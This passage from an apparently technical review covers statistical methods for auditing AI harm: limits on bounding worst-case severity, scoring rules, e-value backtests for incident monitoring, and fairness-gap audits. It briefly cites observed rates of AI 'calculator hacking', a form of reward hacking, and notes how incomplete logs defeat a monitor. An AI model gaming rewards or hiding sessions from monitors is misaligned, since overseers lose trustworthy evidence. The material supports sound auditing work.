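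Extra reports don't solve it either. Suppose the mean determined the worst possible severity. An auditor could pool a system with mean 1 and another with mean 2 in different proportions. The pool's mean would take every value between 1 and 2, while its worst harm would stay the same. All means between 1 and 2 would therefore correspond to the same worst harm, and the same argument applies to any other range. Brehmer and Strokorb extended this reasoning to longer lists of reports and proved that the elicitation complexity of max-functionals is infinite under mild conditions, including that each number on the list has its own scoring function and changes continuously with the mixing proportion.

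The result has an exception when severity is graded on a fixed scale. With five grades of harm, the probabilities of four determine the fifth, and together they determine the worst grade that can occur. But reporting that the top grade has probability zero gets almost the same expected penalty as reporting one in a trillion.

### Why reporting the whole distribution doesn't help

The problem with the top grade also arises without a fixed scale. An evaluator can ask a developer for its whole predicted distribution of harm and score it with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose average is lowest when the prediction is the true distribution. A popular one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each threshold, it takes the predicted probability that harm stays at or below the threshold, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. It then adds up the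 squares over all thresholds.

Suppose a system does harm of size 100 in one session in a million and harm of size 1 in all others. One developer correctly predicts these probabilities, while another predicts that harm is always 1. Both forecasts have an average CRPS penalty of about 0.0001, and the true forecast's is lower by only one ten-billionth. Even in a session with harm of size 100, the false forecast's penalty is 99 and the true forecast's is only 0.0002 lower.

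A log penalty would be infinite for a developer who had ruled out the harm that occurred. But it does little to discourage developers from giving a tiny probability to a harm that never occurs. If harm is always 1 and a developer predicts a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm of size 1,000, the predicted worst case is a thousand times too high, but the expected log penalty rises by only about one trillionth.

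Brehmer and Strokorb proved that all proper scoring rules with finite expected penalties have this weakness. If a max-functional can take a value above the true one, some forecast with that false value has an expected penalty arbitrarily close to the best possible. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a whole class of scoring rules doesn't avoid the problem.

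### Lower bounds on the worst case

Data can still show that a claim about the worst case is too low. If an agent does harm of size 40 in a test, its worst possible severity is at least 40, and later tests can raise that bound but not lower it.

Sampled sessions can't give a reliable finite upper bound on a system's worst harm without an assumption. Suppose an auditor has a rule that calculates an upper bound from 1,000 sessions, and the bound is right at least 95% of the time for every possible system. System A's worst harm is 1. A second system is the same as A, except that harm of size H is added to one in a million sessions. A sample of 1,000 sessions from the second system has a 99.9% chance of containing none of the altered ones, so it nearly always looks like a sample from A. For the rule to be right about the second system, the bound must therefore be at least H in about 95% of samples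 from A as well. This holds for every H, so the bound for A must be infinite in about 95% of samples. A larger sample doesn't help, because the added harm can be made rarer.

Even the mean has a similar problem if outcomes are unlimited in both directions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the theorem, proved by R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage in 1956, that no method can guarantee a finite confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), a known lower limit on the outcomes makes it possible to put a lower bound on the mean. Harm scores usually have such a limit, because harm can't be negative. If 100 of 1,000 sampled sessions did harm of size 10, an auditor can be 95% confident that such sessions make up at least 8.4% of all sessions. The mean harm is then at least 0.84, whatever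 happens in the other sessions.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) described a general way to get lower bounds. The auditor finds a set of distributions that contains the true one with, say, 95% confidence, then takes the metric's lowest value in that set.

An auditor who needs an upper bound can instead estimate one for how often harm exceeds a given level. If none of 1,000 sessions caused harm above 40, she can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of sessions do. A developer can also limit the worst case by design. If an agent's payment account blocks any spending above $500, the agent can't lose more than that from the account, regardless of how many sessions have been tested.

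An auditor can also assume a shape for the tail. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) divides the largest outcomes by a high threshold taken from the same sample and scores the resulting ratios. As the sample grows and the threshold rises, these scores can distinguish forecasts with different extreme value indices. But the method relies on the tail following a power law, and the auditor can't confirm from a finite sample that the power law continues beyond the largest harm she has seen.

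### Scoring forecasts only after disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that scoring forecasts only when a disaster occurs rewards alarmists. An evaluator might score this way because extreme harm has so little effect on average penalties. The paper's simulation had 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of that part. The informed forecaster reported the predictable part, the uninformed one always reported the overall mean of 0, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to the informed forecast.

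| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. An extreme outcome usually combines a high predictable part with unusually large noise, so even the best possible forecast tends to be too low on those occasions. Scoring only those occasions also ignores the extremist's false alarms on all the others. The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable and disappears when there is little noise.

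Lerch and colleagues mention the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If an AI company reviewed its analysts' forecasts only after serious incidents, the analysts would likewise do best by always predicting danger.

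Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Of all the sessions an analyst gave a 10% chance of harm, about 10% should turn out harmful. This exposes an analyst who exaggerates the risk, because the sessions without harm count too.

An evaluator who cares most about high harm can use a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above a chosen level. Every session still contributes, so false alarms raise the penalty. In the simulation, this score was 0.018 for the informed forecaster, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist. This restores the right order but barely separates the first two. In another of the team's simulations, the ordinary log penalty detected a wrong forecast more often than scores that emphasised the tail.

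### Building metrics from penalties

*Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) starts with a penalty and defines the metric as the report that minimises its average, rather than choosing a metric and then looking for a penalty. Each penalty is the product of two functions, one that increases with the distance between report and outcome and one that can weight reports that are too low differently from those that are too high. Some choices of these functions give the mean, quantiles and expectiles, while others give new metrics. The paper also gives conditions under which the metric has useful properties, such as never falling when harm increases in some sessions and stays the same in the rest.

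One metric their approach covers is the *entropic risk measure*,

(1/β) · log E[exp(βY)],

where a larger β gives more weight to severe harm. It is a one-to-one transformation of an average, so it has a scoring function. With β = 0.1, its value for the coding agent is 1.6, compared with a mean of 1. If the harmful sessions did harm of size 20 instead of 10, the mean would double but the entropic risk would triple to 4.9.

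As β grows, the entropic risk approaches the worst possible severity, but checking it takes more and more data. Suppose a system does harm of size 100 in one session in a million and no harm otherwise. With β = 1, its entropic risk is about 86. A test of 10,000 sessions has a 99% chance of containing no harm, in which case the estimate would be 0.

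## 2022–2026: backtests that can be stopped at any time

The backtests in the dispute over expected shortfall (ES) assume that the auditor decides in advance how many outcomes to collect and runs the test once. But a regulator who receives a bank's losses every day, or a safety team that watches an agent's logs, wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result pushes the false alarm rate above the test's stated error rate. With normally distributed data and ten equally spaced looks, a two-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 19% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

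*E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025; first posted in 2022) compares seven earlier backtests of ES. All seven made assumptions about the form of the forecasts and about the losses, such as their distribution or how they depend on one another. Six also needed a fixed sample size, and their error rates were only approximately correct in large samples. The seventh, by Hoga and Demetrescu, allowed continuous monitoring but assumed a parametric model of the losses. The paper's own method needs none of these assumptions, but the bank has to report its value at risk (VaR) as well as its ES.

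### Evidence as a bettor's capital

Suppose a developer claims that an agent fails in at most 10% of sessions. A monitor who doubts this starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim. Before each session, she stakes a fraction λ of her capital on a ticket that pays 10 per unit staked if the session fails and nothing if it does not. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the ticket pays back its price on average, and if the rate is lower, she loses money on average. Each session multiplies her capital by

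1 − λ + λe,

where e is the payoff per unit staked. A payoff that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the claim is true is an *e-value*. Her capital is an *e-process*. As long as she sets each stake before she sees the outcome, its expected value under a true claim is at most 1 whenever she stops.

This limits how often a true claim can look false. Suppose she stops as soon as her capital reaches 20, and that this happens with probability q. Her expected capital is then at least 20q. It cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 5%. In general, the chance that her capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It holds for every stopping rule, so the monitor can check her capital after each session, stop after a bad week or extend a test past its planned end.

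For the mean of any harm score that can't be negative, the payoff is y/r, the outcome divided by the reported mean. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. If a monitor bet against that forecast with the best stake, about 0.03% of her capital per reply, her capital would reach 20 times its starting value after about 4,100 replies at the average growth rate. That many replies would contain one or two cases. If she watched all 20 categories of misbehaviour, she could keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less by raising the threshold from 20 to 400 times her starting capital, which would take about 8,200 replies to reach.

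### A bet against an understated tail

For a reported VaR z and a reported ES r, Wang and colleagues use the payoff

e = (y − z)₊/((1 − τ)(r − z)).

The numerator is the amount by which the harm exceeds the VaR, and the denominator is the average excess that the two reports imply. The payoff is the ridge backtest rescaled so that it is never negative.

If z is the true VaR, the average of (Y − z)₊/(1 − τ) is ES − z, so the mean payoff is

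(ES − z)/(r − z).

This mean is at most 1 when the reported ES is at least as high as the true one. As before, a false z can only raise the mean, so it can't hide an understated ES.

For system B from the dispute over expected shortfall (ES), with τ = 0.9 and truthful reports of z = 0 and r = 2, the payoff is 5y. The last column describes a more dangerous system, whose true ES is 3.

| Harm | Payoff e | Capital multiplied by (stake 0.05) | Share of sessions, system B | Share of sessions, dangerous system |
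|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.7 | 5% | 10% |

For system B the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 1.7, which is exactly 1. For the dangerous system it is 1.025. Because the multipliers compound, the growth rate is their average logarithm, which is 0.0069 per session for the dangerous system. Growing from 1 to 20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 430 sessions.

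Raising the stake to 0.1 increases the average multiplier to 1.05, but its average logarithm is −0.007, so the monitor would almost certainly lose nearly all her capital in the long run, even though she is betting against a false report. The best fixed stake is about 0.036, which shortens the wait to about 380 sessions, but she would need to know the true distribution to calculate that stake.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose each stake from past data. One rule uses the stake that would have made the capital grow fastest on the payoffs so far. Another first recalculates those payoffs as if today's reports had applied all along, which works better when the losses are stable but the reports fluctuate. The default they recommend, GREM, splits the starting capital equally between the two rules. Ville's guarantee holds for all of these choices because the stake never depends on the outcome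 it is placed on.

The guarantee does require the VaR to be right, or wrong in a harmless way. Other errors in the VaR can cause a false alarm about a correct ES, as they can in the ridge test. Wang and colleagues proved that the test remains valid if a cautious developer overstates the VaR and does not understate the distance between the VaR and the ES, for example by raising both by the same amount.

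In their simulations, the method usually caught a badly wrong model but rarely caught a slight understatement of ES. They generated 1,000 series of 500 trading days with skewed, heavy-tailed losses and set τ to 0.975. When the bank assumed normally distributed shocks, the capital reached 10 in 88% of the series, after 247 days on average. When the bank used the true model but reported an ES 10% too low, the capital reached 10 in only 3.6% of the series. With truthful reports the figure was 0.5%, far below the 10% upper bound given by Ville's inequality. They suggest treating capital of 2, 5 and 10 as successive levels of warning, similar to Basel's coloured zones.

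A different payoff formula would not do much better. Wang and colleagues proved that every useful payoff for ES that never falls as the loss rises is no larger than a mixture of their payoff and a constant payoff of 1. Mixing in a constant is the same as staking less. Detection is slow because the method assumes so little about the losses. Wang and colleagues recommend traditional tests, which often detect more, when the sample size is fixed and the bank supplies a model that the regulator also wants to test.

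A bank could also exploit the way the stakes are chosen. If it overstates its risk for a year, past payoffs are low and the stakes fall to almost nothing, so the test takes a while to detect a later understatement. Choosing stakes from only the last 250 or 500 days limits this. Like the ridge test, the method can't detect an overstated ES.

### Testing expected shortfall without a VaR

Wang and colleagues also proved that no payoff calculated from a single loss and a reported ES alone can work for all distributions. Systems A and B from the dispute over expected shortfall show why. Both have an ES of 2, so the payoff against a report of 2 must average at most 1 for each of them, and therefore at most 1 for an even pool of the two. But the pool's ES is 2.25, so a report of 2 is too low and the payoff would have to average more than 1.

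One workaround is to count outcomes above the reported ES. If the report is adequate, these make up at most a share 1 − τ of cases, so a bet that pays 1/(1 − τ) for each one is fair. But like Basel's exception counts, this method ignores the size of those outcomes. In the dangerous system, 10% of sessions exceed a reported ES of 2, which equals the limit of 1 − τ.

Inserting a VaR estimated from past data into the formula doesn't work either, because any estimation error pushes the mean payoff above 1 when the ES report is exactly right. Wang and Yu (2026) solve this problem in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* by imagining one bettor for each possible VaR. All the bettors use the same stakes, and the monitor records only the lowest capital among them. If the ES report is adequate, the bettor with the true VaR has an expected capital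 of at most 1, and the lowest capital can't exceed hers. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* had sketched this idea in an appendix.

The method needs assumptions because the bettors must share something that stays fixed over time. Wang and Yu's simpler version requires independent losses from one unchanging distribution and uses an initial sample to rule out VaRs that are too low. The version for financial data assumes an AR-GARCH structure, in which each day's expected loss depends on the previous loss and its volatility depends on the size of recent surprises. Once losses are adjusted for both, the VaR must be constant, but the distribution of losses beyond it may change. The reported ES must also exceed the true VaR by a small margin.

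In their simulations of such data, the bank understated the tail component of its ES by 10% at τ = 0.975, and monitoring lasted 500 days. The table shows how often the capital reached 10 with identical stakes.

| What the monitor knows | Normal shocks | Heavy-tailed shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the VaR nor the time-series parameters | 27.7% | 6.3% |
| The parameters only | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Both | 53.8% | 10.6% |

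When shocks are normal, a monitor who knows neither detects the understatement about half as often. Heavy tails reduce detection even more. With them, a monitor who knows everything still misses the understatement about nine times out of ten.

Wang and Yu also tested forecasts of daily losses on the NASDAQ stock index from January 2005 to December 2021. They compared their method with GREM, which also used the reported VaR. Each entry is the number of trading days until the capital reached 10.

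| Distribution assumed in the forecast | ES only | ES and VaR (GREM) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 363 | 541 |
| Student t | 363 | 541 |
| Skewed t | 541 | 2,590 |
| Recent losses, no model | 764 | 934 |
| Skewed t, ES raised by 10% | never | never |

The test without the VaR was faster each time, but the two methods chose their stakes differently and started from different histories, so this doesn't show that withholding the VaR helps. The ES-only results are evidence of understated risk only if the AR-GARCH structure and the margin condition hold. Day 541, which appears three times in the table, was 27 February 2007, when the index fell by almost 4%. Tests of tail risk tend to gain evidence in jumps on days like this and slowly lose capital in between.

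### How many outcomes a monitor needs

*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) uses simulations to find how long a monitor must wait. The table gives the number of independent outcomes needed for an 80% chance that the capital reaches 20, when a developer understates both the VaR and the ES by the same percentage. The heavy-tailed outcomes follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

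| Understated by | Normal, τ = 0.95 | Normal, τ = 0.99 | Heavy-tailed, τ = 0.95 | Heavy-tailed, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 84 | 90 | 176 |
| 20% | 355 | 653 | 842 | 2,343 |
| 10% | 1,610 | 2,861 | 4,118 | over 6,000 |

Halving the understatement from 20% to 10% more than quadruples the number of observations needed. Testing the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 5% also raises the number, because only outcomes beyond the reported VaR can increase the test's capital. For a bank, 6,000 trading days is about 24 years.

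A lower threshold shortens the wait. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend Glenn Shafer's rule, which uses a threshold of 3.5 for an error rate of about 5%. In their simulations with correct, normally distributed forecasts, the capital reached 3.5 within 1,000 observations in 3.7% of runs, and in fewer runs when the tails were heavier. Beyond the distributions they simulated, Ville's inequality guarantees only that a threshold of 3.5 gives false alarms at most 29% of the time, so a regulator who may have to defend a penalty in court would be safer with 20.

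An AI service can collect 6,000 outcomes much faster than a bank, but the tail that matters may be far smaller. Suppose a developer reports a VaR of 0 and an ES of 2 for the worst one in 10,000 sessions, but those sessions actually do harm of size 3. The error is the same as in the dangerous system, with a tail a thousand times smaller. Even with the best stake, the capital would take about 415,000 sessions to reach 20.

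### What an AI incident monitor would need

The evidence in these three papers comes from simulated losses and financial markets, and none of them reports using the approach to monitor AI incidents. In a 2026 article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Ruodu Wang writes that the approach extends beyond banking to any forecast target with a suitable payoff, but he names no application to AI.

The developer would have to publish the VaR and the ES before the sessions they describe, and the monitor would have to fix her stakes by then too. Otherwise either side could adjust its numbers to fit the outcomes. The capital carries over from one report to the next, so the monitor doesn't have to start again after each update. If the capital reaches 20, she can conclude that at least one of the reports was wrong, but not which one.

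Harm also needs a fixed scale. A bank's loss is an amount of money, but someone has to decide whether a leaked password counts as harm of size 1 or 3. If graders change the scale after the developer has filed its reports, the payoffs no longer test what the developer claimed. Hours of repair work or money lost would be easier to defend as a scale than a severity score from another language model.

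The logs must be complete, or at least a random sample. If half the harmful sessions of the dangerous system are missing from the log, harm of size 3 makes up 5.3% of the logged sessions, the mean payoff against a reported ES of 2 falls to 0.79, and the monitor loses money betting against a false report. Missing harmless sessions have the opposite effect. If half of them are missing from system B's log, the mean payoff rises to 1.8 and the monitor raises an alarm against a truthful developer.

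Monitoring AI systems is also harder than monitoring daily trading losses because thousands of sessions run at once and can share a fault. If a bad update makes 1,000 sessions fail on the same afternoon, multiplying their payoffs one by one would count a single event 1,000 times. The monitor can instead average the payoffs of all sessions in a day and place one bet on the average. If the reports are truthful, the expected value of that average is at most 1, however strongly the sessions depend on one another. But a day with a million sessions then counts as one bet, so evidence may again take weeks or months to build up.

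## 2022 onward: gaps between groups

A monitor with complete logs can also check whether a system treats different groups of users alike. The *signed gap* is one group's rate, such as its refusal rate, minus another's, and its sign shows which group fares worse. The *absolute gap* is the size of that difference, ignoring the sign. With more than two groups, auditors often report the *largest gap*, the highest rate minus the lowest.

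The result also depends on which cases the auditor compares. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as fair if its average decision is the same under two chosen conditions. For a filter, the conditions might be "the message is in Swahili" and "the message is in English". The auditor can limit both conditions to cases with the same true label, such as messages that really were harmless. She can also require the two groups to match on a legitimate factor, such as a risk score.

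### How pooling creates a gap

Consider two deployments of an assistant and an even pool of their sessions.

| | Share of users in group A | Refusal rate, group A | Refusal rate, group B | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Deployment 2 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Even pool | 50% | 18% | 42% | −24 points |

In the pooled data, four-fifths of group A's sessions come from deployment 1, so the group's refusal rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. For group B the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 42%. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which pooled data show a relationship that is absent or reversed in every part.

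The two deployments have the same gap and their pool has a different one, so the signed gap fails Osband's pooling condition and therefore has neither a scoring function nor an identification function of its own. It also has no unbiased estimate from a fixed number of sessions of mixed traffic, because each group's rate is a ratio and the gap is not a polynomial in the mixing proportion.

Both figures are correct. Users in group B get more refusals overall because most of them use the stricter deployment, but each deployment treats its own users equally. Retraining the model to remove a bias against group B would therefore address the wrong problem.

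Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found this effect in their own audit of five language models. They asked the models to judge job, loan and emergency-care applications under names that suggested different races and genders. In a side test with two rewordings of the instructions, the schedule that matched names to job applications gave the Black names weaker ones, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 compared with 3.39 for the White names. This made Black names appear to lower an application's rating by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording had almost no effect on the racial gap.

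Pooling can also hide a real difference. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The aggregate results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous contexts the models became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Merging results from different models carries a similar risk. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) studied mental health patients simulated by language models. The models disagreed about how much each demographic trait should change a patient's score. An analysis that ignored this disagreement counted it as unexplained variation. This lowered the F statistic, which compares explained with unexplained variation, from 4.24 to 0.60, and the evidence that traits have combined effects disappeared.

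### Known shares and randomised trials

The signed gap becomes an ordinary average if the auditor knows the share q of sessions that come from group A. Let Y be 1 if the assistant refuses and 0 if it does not, and give each session the value

W = Y/q for group A, and W = −Y/(1 − q) for group B.

Group A's sessions contribute q × (refusal rate of A)/q, or A's refusal rate, to the average of W. Group B's sessions contribute minus B's refusal rate, so the average of W is the signed gap. The sample average of W is therefore an unbiased estimate of that gap. The penalty (x − W)² can be used to rank reported gaps x, and x − W averages zero only when x is the true gap. In deployment 1, a refusal counts 1.25 in group A and −5 in group B, so the average is 0.08 × 1.25 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.

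If deployments have different shares, the auditor can use each deployment's own q. The average of W over the pool is then 0 instead of −24 points, and it equals the average of the gaps within the deployments.

An experimenter can fix the share q by design. In a randomised trial of AI assistance, a coin toss for each patient decides whether the doctor gets the assistant, so q is 1/2 at every hospital. Suppose doctors make errors in 6% of cases with the assistant and 9% without it. If each error counts as +2 with the assistant and −2 without it, and cases without errors count as 0, the average over all cases is 0.06 − 0.09, or −3 percentage points. Pooling hospitals with easy and difficult cases can't create a false effect, because the coin toss gives both arms the same mix.

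Audits that swap names work in the same way. In their main test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models 12 applications per field, each under all 40 names, so every group had identical applications. The shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The test measured only how the models react to names, and a model might react differently to dialect or an explicit statement of race.

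### Absolute gaps and the largest of many

Even when each group's share of users is known, the absolute gap cannot be scored directly. Suppose group A makes up half the users in each of two deployments, and its refusal rate is 20 points higher than group B's in one and 20 points lower in the other. Each deployment has an absolute gap of 20 points, but pooling them equally gives a gap of 0. The fix for the square of a mean also works here. The developer reports the signed gap, and the auditor scores it and then drops the sign.

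Adding the absolute gap between groups to another penalty does not turn that penalty into a score for the gap. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) analyses such sums, which developers use to train fairer classifiers. Any rule with equal rates across groups, including one that refuses everyone, minimises the added term, so the sum can favour a different decision from the original penalty.

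The observed absolute gap is also too large on average, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. Suppose the true refusal rate is 10% in both groups and the auditor has 100 cases from each. The difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/100), or 4.2 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected absolute gap is about 3.4 points. With 1,000 cases from one group and 20 from the other, the expected gap is about 5 points. A small minority can therefore appear to be treated more unequally than a large one because the auditor has fewer of its cases.

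Comparing more groups increases the error in the largest measured gap. With 100 cases per group and a true rate of 10% in each, the largest measured gap averages about 7.6 percentage points among six groups and 9.2 among ten, even though the true gap is zero.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same synthetic profiles under six kinds of name, which combined three racial groups with two genders. To measure noise, they submitted identical inputs twice and took the difference between the scores. They report that in an early draft they misread a spread among the six groups of about 2.4 times this difference as a substantial disparity. For normally distributed noise, the expected range of six scores is 2.25 times that of two, even when names have no effect.

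The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves each application with probability 10%, regardless of the name, two copies of an application get different decisions 18% of the time. With six copies, at least two get different decisions 47% of the time.

Morla and colleagues corrected the comparison by estimating how far six scores would spread from noise alone. They also tested whether names affect the scores by shuffling the group labels within each profile. Shuffling can't change a profile's highest or lowest score, so a test based on the gap between them would never detect an effect. They therefore compared the groups' average scores across all profiles.

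The two methods gave different results on the four models. In two tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the spread exceeded the corrected noise level, but no group scored consistently higher. In four hiring tests, the spread was unremarkable, but the groups' averages differed by more than chance, with white men's names scoring lowest. The effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between repeated calls. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used profiles from the same benchmark, also found that Black names received slightly higher hiring ratings, by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

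### Correcting the bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects the usual summaries of group differences. For the average distance of the groups from their mean, they used Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average size of a noisy quantity is at least the size of its average. They also simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries they tested, including the largest gap and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

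They found the exact bias for the variance between groups. The expected variance of the observed rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the rates. An auditor can estimate the second term from the data and subtract it, a correction that William Cochran introduced in 1954 for a different purpose.

The algebra is simplest for the squared gap between two groups. Let a and b be the observed refusal rates in samples of n and m cases, with true rates p and r. Then

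E[(a − b)²] = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)/n + r(1 − r)/m.

The last two terms are the bias. The quantity a(1 − a)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/n, and the same formula works for the other group, so subtracting both estimates removes the bias exactly. If the assistant refuses 14 of 100 cases in one group and 8 of 100 in the other, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0020. This leaves 0.0016, which corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of the observed 6, though taking the square root brings back some bias.

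Lum and colleagues estimated the sampling variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes little difference in large groups. Dividing by n − 1 is impossible in a group with one member, and sampling error cannot be estimated from one case. Single-member groups are common when auditors combine several attributes. In one widely used data set, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Lum and colleagues also replaced negative estimates with zero, which reintroduces an upward bias.

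Analysts often use the *bootstrap* to put an interval around the corrected variance. It draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the estimate each time. Each new sample contains the noise of the original data plus the noise of the resampling, but the usual correction subtracts only one of the two. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, none of the 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

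They then trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear racial and age differences in how often the classifier recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero. A developer who trusted the first result might have made the classifier less accurate for everyone to remove a difference that could be noise. But the corrected result doesn't show that the groups fare equally, because the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

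*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) handles small samples by smoothing a group's results with information from reference groups. This reduces noise, but it can also understate a real gap if the small group differs from the reference groups.

### Reporting each group's rate

Developers can avoid the Simpson problem by reporting each group's rate instead of the gap. The auditor scores each rate by squared error on that group's sessions only. The reported rates are then 10% for both groups in one deployment and 50% for both in the other. Because these pairs differ, the pooling condition does not restrict the pool. Anyone can calculate the signed gap, the absolute gap or a ratio from the two rates.

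However, the total penalty ranks pairs of rates, not gaps. If both true rates are 10%, a developer who reports 20% for each group has the correct gap but ranks below one who reports 10% and 12%. Scoring only the gap requires either known shares or cases drawn in pairs, one from each group. The difference within a pair averages to the signed gap, so it can be used in the same way as W.

Both methods require the auditor to know each user's group. Health insurers, for example, often don't have data on patients' race, so they estimate its probability from surnames and addresses. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues showed in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) that gaps calculated from such probabilities can remain wrong no matter how many patients the data include.

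Suppose half the users belong to group A, and each user's chance of belonging to it is estimated from names and addresses as 50%, which is right on average. If the system refuses 20% of group A and 10% of group B, weighting each refusal by these probabilities gives a rate of 15% for both groups and a gap of zero, because two-thirds of refused users belong to group A but the probabilities put that share at half. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend recalculating the gap under a range of assumed errors in the group probabilities, both for cases the system got wrong and for cases it got right, and reporting the resulting range.

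### Betting against a claim of equal treatment

Chugg and colleagues turned the signed gap into a sequential test. The auditor takes one case from each group at a time and multiplies her capital by

1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A),

where Y is 1 for a refusal and she chooses the stake λ before seeing the pair. If the two refusal rates are equal, this factor averages 1, so her capital is an e-process and she can reject equal treatment once it has grown from 1 to 20.

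If the rates are 10% and 30%, the best fixed stake is about 0.6, and the capital takes about 50 pairs to reach 20 at its average growth rate. If the rates are 10% and 12%, it takes about 2,900 pairs. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to one over the square of the gap between the rates, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The claim the auditor tests depends on how she forms the pairs. If she takes both users from the same deployment, she tests for a gap within deployments, and the system in the example with 10% and 50% refusal rates raises no more false alarms than any other fair system. If she draws each user from the merged logs, she compares overall refusal rates of 18% and 42%. Pairing cases from the same period also avoids extra false alarms when refusal rates rise or fall for everyone.

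Few developers would claim a gap of exactly zero. To test a claim that the absolute gap is at most ε, the auditor splits her capital equally between two bets, one for each direction. The first bet multiplies its half by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − ε), and the second uses the same formula with the groups swapped. The stake λ can't be negative in either bet, because a negative stake would make money when the gap is smaller than ε. She rejects the claim if either half grows 40-fold, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 5%. An auditor can therefore refute an upper limit on the absolute gap, even though no scoring function ranks reports of that gap.

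Showing that a gap is small requires evidence against a large gap in each direction. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for models ranking four job applicants. Their first sample was too small to settle the question, so they collected more data after seeing its result. The error rate of an ordinary test doesn't account for this. Before collecting the extra data, they set a margin of 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking effect an earlier study had reported. The data limited any penalty for Black names to 0.052 positions. For loans and emergency care, their samples were too small to rule out an effect of that size.

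Chugg and colleagues also allow for data collected for another purpose. If the records over-represent one region, the auditor weights each case by its population frequency divided by its sampling frequency. She must also bet less so that a heavily weighted case can't make her capital negative, and smaller bets lengthen the test. On credit, census and health insurance data, betting usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated permutation tests corrected for multiple looks. Without that correction, the permutation tests were occasionally faster than betting but raised far too many false alarms.

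### Gaps at the same risk score

A lender might defend unequal approval rates between groups by saying that the groups differ in risk. The auditor then needs to check whether approval depends on group among applicants with the same risk score. If the score has only a few grades, the auditor can compare the groups within each grade and combine the results.

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the claim is untestable without further assumptions when the score is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the claim is true, then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the claim is false, regardless of sample size.

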